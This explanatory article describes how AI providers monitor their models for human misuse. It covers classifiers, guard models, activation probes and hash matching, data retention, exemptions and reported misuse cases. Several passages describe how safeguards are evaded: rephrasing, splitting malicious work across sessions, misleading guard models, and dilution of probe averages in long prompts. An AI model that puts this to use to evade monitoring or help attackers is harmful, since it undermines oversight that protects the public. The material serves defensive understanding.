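# How AI companies monitor the use of their systems for misuse, and which teams do the work

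## What misuse monitoring is and the steps it consists of

In misuse monitoring, companies that run AI models check how people use them, look for uses that the law or the companies' own rules forbid, and act on what they find. A provider is a company that runs a model and answers requests to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. A deployer is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, and the provider's monitoring usually extends to the deployer's customers. Misbehaviour by the models themselves is a separate problem with its own methods.

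Software does most of the checking because there is too much traffic for people to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company's automatic checks process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. People handle uncertain or serious cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That total also includes accounts banned for breaching the terms of service or for being in countries the company does not serve, so it is a poor guide to how many people attempt fraud or more serious misuse.

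### Inputs, outputs and usage policies

In a chat app such as ChatGPT, the input is whatever a person types or uploads and the output is the reply. Through a programming interface (API), a deployer's software sends the request, and the input usually includes standing instructions from the deployer, earlier messages and documents as well as the end user's words. When Google monitors its Gemini API for abuse, it therefore logs the prompt, any contextual information sent with it, and the output. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Every page it opens becomes new input, and its outputs include commands that run on other computers, so a harmful output can itself be a break-in.

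Providers check all this against their usage policies, the published rules on what their systems may be used for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including users of its own apps and end users of deployers' products, and it makes people responsible for what their agents do through tools. The policy tracker ConductAtlas dates the current version to 12 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later and cover mostly the same topics.

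Cybercrime comes first on most lists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The same report describes a fraud in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, where some 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people within two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human. An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) links one to accounts that wrote posts for a supposed think tank. Of 36 articles sampled from the think tank's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. As an example of weapons misuse, Anthropic's report describes a cell in northern Yemen that used the company's model, Claude, to develop guidance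 software for rockets. A request for tactics to attack a particular person would fall under violence. Under child abuse, the policies forbid sexual images of children, real or generated (child sexual abuse material, CSAM). They also forbid using AI for grooming, for instance to generate messages in which an adult poses as a minor.

These are the companies' own accounts of people they caught, and Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel rather than as typical misuse.

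Misuse also includes activities that may be legal. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, and Anthropic forbids erotic chats. Whether a request breaks the rules can also depend on who makes it, since Anthropic lets security researchers apply for adjusted safeguards and OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners. A reviewer therefore often needs to know who the customer is as well as what the request says.

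### The six steps, and one request that passes through them

OpenAI once relied more on approval in advance. Until November 2022 it required developers to register their applications; it then dropped the requirement and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog of its policies. (The October 2026 revision brought prior approval back for one group, platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.)

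Misuse monitoring has six steps. The provider records exchanges, scores them, reviews those that look suspicious, takes action on the accounts involved, investigates the serious cases, and uses the findings to improve the checks.

Suppose a man opens a chat account and asks for a week of affectionate messages, in natural American English, from a widowed engineer to a woman he has met online. The last message should mention a trading site. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar misuse by scammers, who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously foreign than the usual scam messages.

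**Record.** The provider stores each request and reply with the account they belong to. How long it keeps them depends on the product and the contract. Some services record later. Under the procedure in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, automatic checks run first, and Google may log a customer's prompts if the checks find something that needs a closer look.

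**Score.** A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to break a given rule, scores the exchange. The man's first request gets a middling score, since a novelist might ask for the same thing. Over the next days he asks for the same messages to thirty other women, then for excuses to avoid a video call. Together, these requests make his account stand out, even though no single message does. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service describes a second layer of scoring for such patterns, which weighs how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional.

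When a score is high, Anthropic can immediately add instructions that steer the model's reply away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A blocked reply does not by itself count as a violation under Anthropic's policy, which is sensible because such checks are often wrong.

**Review.** At Microsoft, another AI model may look at the flagged material first, and an employee may step in if the model's confidence is too low. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation, or pass it on for closer examination. In the invented example, the reviewer finds that the account's messages involve thirty women, the same widowed engineer and the same trading site, and has little doubt that it is a scam.

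**Act.** Enforcement ranges from a warning to limits on use to a permanent ban. Providers tend to be more patient with business customers. Microsoft notifies them by email and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually lets them explain or fix the problem. The man loses his account, though he may appeal. If he had threatened to kill one of the women, the provider might also have told the police.

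**Investigate.** Banning one account does little if the man has six more, so investigators look for others that share his trading site, payment details or network address. They find a small group working from the same script, close the accounts and pass the site's address to other companies. In the dating-app case, Anthropic likewise shared its findings with the AI companies whose models had generated the pictures and short replies.

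**Improve the checks.** Engineers can use the reviewed conversations to test and retrain the classifier, so that the same script with a widowed surgeon scores higher next time. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes regular audits in which the enforcement team checks whether classifiers sort content correctly, and continual changes to the thresholds for action.

Most exchanges never get past the second step, and few go through all six. The steps can also happen in reverse order. OpenAI's inquiry into the supposed think tank, for example, began with AI-generated social media posts and widened to the website and the whole operation.

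### Why providers also train models to refuse

The man's first request might instead have failed because the model declined it. Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, which changes the model itself. Monitoring adds separate programs and people around the model without changing it, and they can keep working after the model has answered.

AI companies first train their models to refuse harmful requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) judges current training methods not robust enough to prevent all misuse. It describes separate monitors as standard for the most capable models. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A refusal alone doesn't stop such an attacker, who can rephrase the request and try again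 until someone notices the pattern and closes the account.

Some harmful uses also involve requests that look harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse them. One Iranian operator whom Anthropic investigated sent openly malicious requests, and Claude declined nine out of ten. The safeguards worked less well when he split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions. The dating-app studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and the model stayed in character in nearly every exchange that investigators sampled.

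Monitoring, by contrast, can come too late, because the man may have sent the thirty sets of messages before a reviewer reads them. So a provider wants the model to stop obvious misuse immediately and the monitors to catch misuse that only becomes clear over many requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this layering, known as defence in depth, as a core principle of risk management.

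Another reason to combine refusals with monitoring is that a model that refused everything suspicious would turn away historians, nurses and novelists with legitimate questions. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about violence while leaving out operational detail, which is easier for a provider to allow if it can also see what a user asks next. In biology, Anthropic concluded from research on toxins that a classifier cannot reliably determine a scientist's intent from technical text, so it also wants evidence about the account and the institution.

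### How to count a check's mistakes

Three numbers measure how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (also called the "probability of false alarm" in Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics*). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The table shows the results of applying one hypothetical classifier to two sets of requests.

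| | Fraud is common | Fraud is rare |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent requests | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 90 | 990 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9 | 99 |
| All flagged | 17 | 107 |
| Recall | 8 of 10 = 80% | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 9 of 90 = 10% | 99 of 990 = 10% |
| Precision | 8 of 17 = 47% | 8 of 107 = 7% |

The classifier is equally good at telling fraudulent requests from harmless ones in both columns. Its precision is much lower in the second because harmless requests outnumber fraudulent ones by so much that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

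If a provider requires a higher score before flagging anything, it flags fewer harmless users but usually misses more fraud. Google advises in its machine-learning course that recall, the share of real cases caught, should come first when a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. By that reasoning, a provider would accept many false alarms about biological weapons and far fewer about spam.

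When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful test segments, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a second language model to read the text. Suppose that one session in a thousand is harmful and that the classifier performs as well on whole sessions as on segments. Among 100,000 sessions, it would flag 93 of the 100 harmful ones and up to 4,995 harmless ones. At that upper limit, fewer than two flags in a hundred would be correct. A provider that banned people on a single flag would then mostly ban innocent users, so a flag is better treated as a reason for further review.

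### Who does the work

Security protects the provider's own systems, models and data against intruders. Trust and safety writes the usage rules, reviews cases and decides on enforcement. Counter-abuse builds the systems that stop fake accounts, payment fraud and automated abuse at scale. Companies do not always divide their teams this way. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, includes specialists in policy, enforcement, threat intelligence, data science and engineering.

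### Models that people run themselves

All of this monitoring depends on requests passing through the provider's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, and the developer sees none of that use.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This admission is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,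 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily switch them off. The developer also cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

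The largest open-weight models need so much computing power and skill that Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The lack of oversight is also part of the value of open weights, for example to an organisation whose sensitive data must not leave its premises. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, so a person banned by a provider can switch to a fairly capable open-weight model.

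In one of Anthropic's cases, a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, so the subscriber lost Claude's engineering help. The ban did not affect the platform, because it runs on local models on the agency's premises.

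## What is recorded, how long it is kept and who may read it

Providers' storage rules limit what misuse they can catch later. A provider can check a single request and then discard the text. But to find out whether thirty affectionate letters come from one scammer, an investigator needs weeks of messages and a way to link them to a person. The rules vary by company, product and sometimes contract.

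### What a provider can record

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company collects prompts, replies, uploaded files, shared screens, the intermediate steps the model takes, data from connected apps, device identifiers and the user's general location from the consumer version of Gemini. If Gemini works in a remote browser, Google also collects screenshots and the cookies that hold website logins.

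OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for API customers may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. OpenAI separately classes account details, billing information and usage statistics as "system data", which may leave the region where a customer has chosen to store its content.

| Record | What it can include | Detection tasks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompts, replies, a deployer's instructions | Judging one request; comparing many |
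| Files and images | Uploads, shared screens, generated pictures | Finding CSAM |
| Tool calls | Commands, pages opened, data from connected apps | Seeing what an agent did |
| Account | User profile, organisation, usage over time | Counting repeat violations |
| Payment | Subscription, billing details | Payment fraud; linking accounts |
| Device and network | Device identifiers, browser, network address | Linking accounts; spotting stolen logins |
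| Classifier scores | Type and severity of suspected harm | Spotting patterns without rereading the text |

The last column is partly inference, because companies describe what they collect in much more detail than how they use each item. Google gives eight purposes for the data on its list, and only one is protecting Google, its users and the public, so the list is a poor guide to what its abuse investigators look at.

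Account and network data are most useful when the text of a request looks innocent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had taken over a business customer's login credentials, which is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. A request to debug a script, for example, becomes suspicious if it arrives at three in the morning from a country where the customer has no staff.

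These records are less detailed when a request comes through a deployer's product. The provider then usually sees the deployer's account and server, and only the deployer knows whose device sent the request.

### How long the records last

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the rules for consumers, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets them for businesses. A third document, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, applies to its most capable models, at present all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Google has separate rules for the Gemini app, the Gemini API (under Google's *Additional usage policies*) and the models it sells through Google Cloud. The OpenAI row below covers its API, and the Microsoft row covers Foundry, the cloud service that now includes Azure OpenAI. Neither row covers the companies' consumer assistants, ChatGPT and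 Copilot.

| Service | Ordinary period | Flagged or reviewed material | Date of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Undated; lists GPT-6 models |
| Anthropic, consumer Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Undated |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Undated |
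| Anthropic, covered models for businesses | 30 days, even for most customers with zero retention elsewhere | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it | 9 June 2026 |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns activity saving off | Up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed | October 2026 |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | In force for paying customers since 13 December 2024 |
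| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days | Undated; lists Gemini 4 |
| Google Cloud, strongest models | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Undated; lists Gemini 4 |
| Microsoft, Foundry | No general abuse log | A sample, with no stated time limit | 3 October 2025 |

The start date for the Gemini API comes from a Google email that the programmer Simon Willison, in *Preview*, quoted at the time.

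The periods in the table are for ordinary use, and some features keep data longer. For example, OpenAI's API can store whole conversations until the customer deletes them. However, OpenAI keeps no abuse log for audio transcription.

Suppose the man posing as a widowed engineer uses Claude's consumer app and deletes his chats every evening. They disappear from his history immediately, but Anthropic may keep them for up to 30 days, or up to two years if its automatic systems flag them. If he used Gemini with activity saving off, Google would ordinarily have only his last 72 hours of chats, which may not be enough to link his conversations about thirty women. Google reserves the right to keep some data longer to prevent fraud and abuse.

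Anthropic can keep classifier scores for five years after it deletes the text they were based on. During that time it can see that it flagged an account for fraud but can't read the messages to check whether the flag was right, so an old score on its own is weak evidence of misuse.

### Microsoft's abuse monitoring, step by step

Microsoft describes in unusual detail how a flagged exchange reaches a human reader. For example, a Swedish shop might run its customer assistant on Azure OpenAI, and a user might repeatedly try to persuade the assistant to ignore its safety rules.

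Microsoft's filters check every prompt and reply in real time, and a second layer then scores the shop's traffic as a whole. Microsoft says repeated attempts to get round the safeguards are likely to raise the score.

When signs of abuse appear, Microsoft may select a sample of the shop's prompts and replies for review. An AI model reviews the sample first, and Microsoft does not store the text for this step. An employee may take over if the model is unsure or unavailable, and Microsoft stores prompts and replies for that review in a database that keeps each customer's material separate.

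Microsoft requires reviewers who read exchanges in this database to work from specially secured computers, get a team manager's approval each time they need access, and look up individual exchanges by their request numbers. They may read only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, so a reviewer could read an innocent message from the shop if it is part of a suspicious series.

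Since the Swedish shop's service is in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the employees who read its material must be there too. Microsoft also stores the material in the geographical area the customer has chosen. But if the shop has picked the "Global" type of service, Microsoft may run the model outside Europe, anywhere the model is offered, and only the stored data stay in the chosen area.

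The September 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* said that the company stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Many descriptions of this process include that log, which was correct in 2024. By October 2025, Microsoft had replaced the sentence with the one about a sample and no longer gave a number of days. It had also begun to allow reviewers to open suspicious patterns as well as flagged items.

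Customers probably gain some privacy from this change, since Microsoft holds less of their ordinary traffic. But if Microsoft starts keeping prompts only after the first signs of abuse, investigators may not be able to see what the user sent before then.

### Who may read the records at Google and Anthropic

Trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of consumer Gemini chats to improve the product and enforce Google's rules. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. Turning off activity saving stops the reviews for product improvement, but reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

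For the Gemini API, Google limits access to authorised employees, who assess flagged material through an internal review platform.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company retains from covered models. If automatic systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can be given access to it, and the company records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The log deters snooping only if someone checks it, and eligible organisations can do some of the checking themselves by getting their own audit logs.

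Many large companies encrypt their cloud data with keys they manage themselves, so that they can cut off access by withdrawing the key. Google Cloud does not use customers' keys for its abuse-monitoring logs, so customers have less control over these records than they may expect.

### Exemptions and the checks that still run

A hospital or law firm may not be allowed to let a provider's staff read its prompts. Providers offer such customers exemptions, which mostly end storage and human reading but leave the automatic checks in place.

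Microsoft calls its exemption modified abuse monitoring. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, so a small firm that signs up online normally cannot. If Microsoft approves the application, it stops storing prompts for abuse monitoring and no employee reviews them. A customer can confirm this in its account settings, where an entry for content logging changes to "false".

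Microsoft may still review each prompt and reply automatically as the system processes it. If Microsoft finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, it can restrict the customer's access and may ask the customer to switch human review back on to avoid further restrictions.

Microsoft warns that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate". It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. The first automated judgement is wrong often enough that Microsoft normally has people check the cases where the model was unsure, and the exemption removes that check. An exempt customer may therefore have to explain false alarms that a reviewer would have dismissed. Microsoft advises these customers to be ready to respond to its notices to avoid an interruption.

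OpenAI offers two exemptions that keep customers' text out of its abuse-monitoring logs, and customers need its approval for either. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, other API features can still store data for the customer's own use, such as earlier replies that a program needs to continue a conversation. Zero Data Retention also turns off some of that storage, though a few features, including file storage, still keep data. In return, the customer takes responsibility for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

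Neither exemption covers suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI scans images and files when they arrive, and if its classifier detects possible CSAM, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires providers to report apparent CSAM. Zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

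Google Cloud customers who accepted the standard online terms are subject to prompt logging for most Google models, while those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. An earlier version of the rules from 2026 included a form for other customers to request an exemption, but the current rules for these models do not.

Google stores some data even from exempt customers unless they take further steps. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists a cache that keeps data for up to 24 hours to speed up replies, and search logs that are kept for three days. Customers can disable the cache, but they can avoid the search logs only by not using Google Search with the model.

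### Stricter rules for the most capable models

All four companies now restrict exemptions for at least some of their strongest models, or reserve the right to do so. Anthropic went furthest by requiring 30 days of retention for certain models from 9 June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. A business with zero retention had to turn storage on in the part of its account where it wanted to use them, but could keep zero retention for older models.

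Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. That is a good reason to keep some record, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right length.

Ten weeks later OpenAI offered customers an alternative. Under its Private Safety Processing, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, where automatic systems examine related requests together. If the systems find likely misuse, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the text, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with the customer's keys.

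Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches, which have since become more similar. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which, like OpenAI's system, will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to this traffic, and that Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement.

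OpenAI can now declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if it gives written notice in advance. In one version, OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted form and bars people from reading it unless the law requires them to. In the other, used when OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read what the classifiers flag.

Google Cloud logs all prompts and replies and keeps them for up to 30 days when customers use models it calls "Advanced AI". These are every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. A customer can avoid the logging only if the model's developer offers zero retention and approves the project.

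Google Cloud applies a similar rule to one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may keep those logs for 30 days inside the customer's own environment. If the customer has a master agreement, Google's staff are not allowed to read them, and Google describes this arrangement as meeting zero-retention standards. Microsoft says only that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off.

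"Zero data retention" has thus become a looser term. It used to mean that the text was not kept after the model had answered. Under some newer arrangements, the text is stored for days or weeks where the provider's software can analyse it but its staff cannot read it.

It is harder to decide what to do about a flag without reading the messages behind it. Anthropic sends the flags from its new system to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's login, but it would work badly if the customer itself were the wrongdoer. OpenAI receives each flag's category and severity and can act on them, but it can read the messages only if the customer shares them.

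## Automatic checks on single requests and replies

Most flags start with software that examines one request or one reply at a time. Providers use four main kinds of check. They compare files with fingerprints of known illegal material, run classifiers trained on labelled examples, ask a second language model to apply a written policy, and examine the answering model's internal numbers. Providers need other methods to detect harm that appears only across many messages.

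| Check | Input | Output | When it usually runs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint matching | An image or video file | Match or no match | When the file arrives | Very low | Finds only material already on a list |
| Trained classifier | A request, reply or picture | A score for each rule | Before, during or after the reply | Low to moderate | Unreliable on content unlike its training examples |
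| Language model with a policy | Text plus written rules | A verdict or a score | Before the reply or once it is complete | High | Cost, delay and errors on borderline requests |
| Probe | The answering model's internal states | A score, if needed for every token | While the model reads and writes | Very low | Works for one model and one policy |

OpenAI checks ChatGPT's image generation at three points. Text classifiers examine the request before generation starts, image classifiers examine any picture the user supplies, and a final check examines the finished image before the user sees it. The first check avoids the computation needed to make a forbidden picture, but it has to predict the picture's content from a description, while the final check can examine the content directly.

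Text is harder to check before the user sees it because chat apps display the reply as the model writes it. A check that needs the whole reply finishes after the user has already seen it. The provider can hold the text back, which makes the user wait, or use a check fast enough to keep up with the model. For agents, the last useful time to check is just before a command runs, and Alfano and colleagues note that a text monitor can inspect held-back output at that point. A check that runs later can't prevent the harm in that exchange, but it can be slower and more thorough.

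### Matching files against known material

An ordinary file fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if one pixel changes. To find copies of a known picture, providers therefore use perceptual hashes, which describe roughly what the picture looks like. A program shrinks the picture, drops the fine detail and turns the remaining pattern of light and dark into a string of, say, 256 ones and zeros. It then compares two strings, a and b, by counting the positions at which they differ:

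D(a, b) = number of positions i at which aᵢ ≠ bᵢ

Suppose a provider treats two pictures as the same if D is 30 or less. A compressed copy of a known image differs from the original at 12 positions, so it matches. An unrelated holiday photo differs at about 128 positions, the number expected by chance, so it does not match. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also raise the risk of matching an innocent picture.

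The provider needs only the strings, so it can search for illegal pictures without keeping any. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to lists from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hub for CSAM, and from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It also names software, including Meta's PDQ for matching and YouTube's CSAI Match for video. For its own products, OpenAI uses a library from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and fingerprints of material that OpenAI's child-safety team has flagged.

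A match is strong evidence because someone has already examined the original, but newly made material is not on any list. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software, attributes much of the new material to sexual blackmail of children and to generative AI. Fingerprints help an AI company mostly with uploads, because a picture that a model has just generated is also new. They help even less with text, since two requests for the same fraud may not share a sentence.

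### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier can score content that nobody has seen before. Developers collect examples, label each one as allowed or forbidden, and adjust the classifier until forbidden examples get high scores and allowed ones get low scores. It might then give a new message 0.83 for fraud and 0.02 for violence. The same method works for other media, and OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

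Most such classifiers are much smaller than the models they monitor, so they run fast and need fairly little computing power. They are less reliable on content that differs from their training examples, which researchers call distribution shift. A classifier trained on short English chats may do badly on a long Portuguese one, or on a type of fraud that appeared after its training.

It is hard to collect enough realistic examples of rare and dangerous requests. Anthropic addressed this with constitutional classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and had language models write example requests and replies based on it. It then trained one classifier on the requests and another on the replies. If the rules change, the company can edit the list and generate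 new examples.

Testers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on many questions. Anthropic's 2026 successor to this system adds probes, mainly to reduce the cost.

### How accurate is OpenAI's classifier for abuse images?

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier on 16 November 2026. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it on restricted data from past cases. The classifier estimates whether a picture is CSAM and separately signals whether it may be AI-generated. Organisations can use it for free with OpenAI's approval, which requires them to have a way to review flagged pictures and report abuse.

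Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's main estimates from a test on user-uploaded pictures. The new classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, and its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct.

These two improvements are really the same one. If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures, the new one would flag 520 and find about as much abuse among them. Its precision would therefore be about 1.9 times as high (1,000/520), and reviewers would look at considerably fewer innocent or irrelevant pictures. But the ratio isn't enough to work out the precision itself, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%.

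Three early partners each reported a different measure. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is its precision for those flags on one company's traffic. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a figure that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

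OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. According to ROOST, it is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. In it, OpenAI reports weaker results for pictures of the youngest children and says it had not yet tested the classifier on video. OpenAI also warns that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where abuse may be much rarer.

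The most worrying result is that detection was worst for Black children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse pictures tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of these pictures, two and a half to four times the share it missed in the other groups. If the test pictures resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected than abuse of other children.

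Camille François, one of the article's co-authors, works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own software at launch. This connection is a reason for some caution about the praise in the title, but hardly a reason to doubt a figure that reflects badly on the product. Other developers do not publish such results, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers have the same gap.

### A second language model with a written policy

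A provider can also give a language model a written policy and ask it whether a request or reply breaks that policy. Models built for this purpose are called guard models. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, is an early example.

In the case of the man posing as a widowed engineer, the policy might forbid messages that deceive someone about the sender's identity to get money, but allow fiction and training material about scams. The guard model receives this policy with his request and returns a verdict. If the provider later decides to allow scam-awareness games, it can add a sentence to the policy, whereas a trained classifier would usually need new examples and more training.

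Some guard models can apply several policies at once. OpenAI tested this ability in its gpt-oss-safeguard models, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy supplied. Despite their small size, the models did better than gpt-5-thinking, a more general model. So specialised training can matter more than size for this task, at least on the developer's own test.

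The main drawback is cost, because the guard model has to process the whole text again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss much more. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

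Using a larger model does not eliminate errors either. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 6.71% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 14.09% for Flash, but it missed 16.01% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash. The researchers tried eight other wordings of their instructions without a significant improvement.

A yes-or-no verdict also gives the provider no threshold to adjust. The text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested instead returned whole numbers from 0 to 100, which lets the provider set a threshold, although many texts get the same score. Users write much of the text that a guard model reads, so they can try to mislead it as they would the main model.

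### What a probe calculates

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list at each layer. These lists, called activations or internal states, reflect what the model has read so far. A probe is a very small classifier that takes activations as input. The model has to calculate them anyway to answer, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

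The simplest type is a linear probe. Take a text of n tokens and one layer of the model, and let xⱼ be the list of d numbers for token j. The probe has its own list of d weights, w, which it learns in training. It multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds the results to get a score for the token:

sⱼ = w · xⱼ = w₁xⱼ₁ + w₂xⱼ₂ + … + w_d xⱼ_d

A mean linear probe then averages the token scores:

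S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Finally, it adds a constant b, also learned in training, and converts the result into a number p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(S + b))

If p is above a chosen threshold, the provider flags the text.

Suppose a one-token text has the list (2, 0, 1), the weights are (1.5, −2, 0.5) and b is −2. The token score is 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. Adding b gives 1.5, so p is about 0.82. Real lists are much longer, with 5,120 numbers per token in one layer of Beam, the model that Alfano and colleagues monitored.

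In training, the probe's penalty for each labelled text is −log p if the text is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. With p at 0.82, the penalty would be about 0.20 for a harmful text and 1.70 for a harmless one. The training program gradually changes the weights and the constant to reduce the total penalty.

A probe needs access to the model's internal states, so a deployer that rents a model through an API cannot add its own. Those states also mean something different in every model, so a provider normally has to retrain its probes when it releases a new one. It normally has to retrain them for a new policy too, because the rule is built into the probe's weights.

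### Why averages fail on long texts

Suppose a harmful passage of ten tokens gets a score of 6 per token, every other token gets −1, and b is zero. If the text has 20 tokens, the average is (60 − 10)/20 = 2.5 and p is 0.92. With 1,000 tokens, the average falls to (60 − 990)/1,000 = −0.93 and p to 0.28. An entirely harmless text would average −1, with a p of 0.27, so the harmful passage barely raises p in the longer text.

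This matters because people now paste whole books and software projects into their prompts. A remedy is to average over short windows and keep only the highest result. With windows of ten tokens:

m_t = (s_{t−9} + … + s_t) / 10

score = the largest m_t in the text

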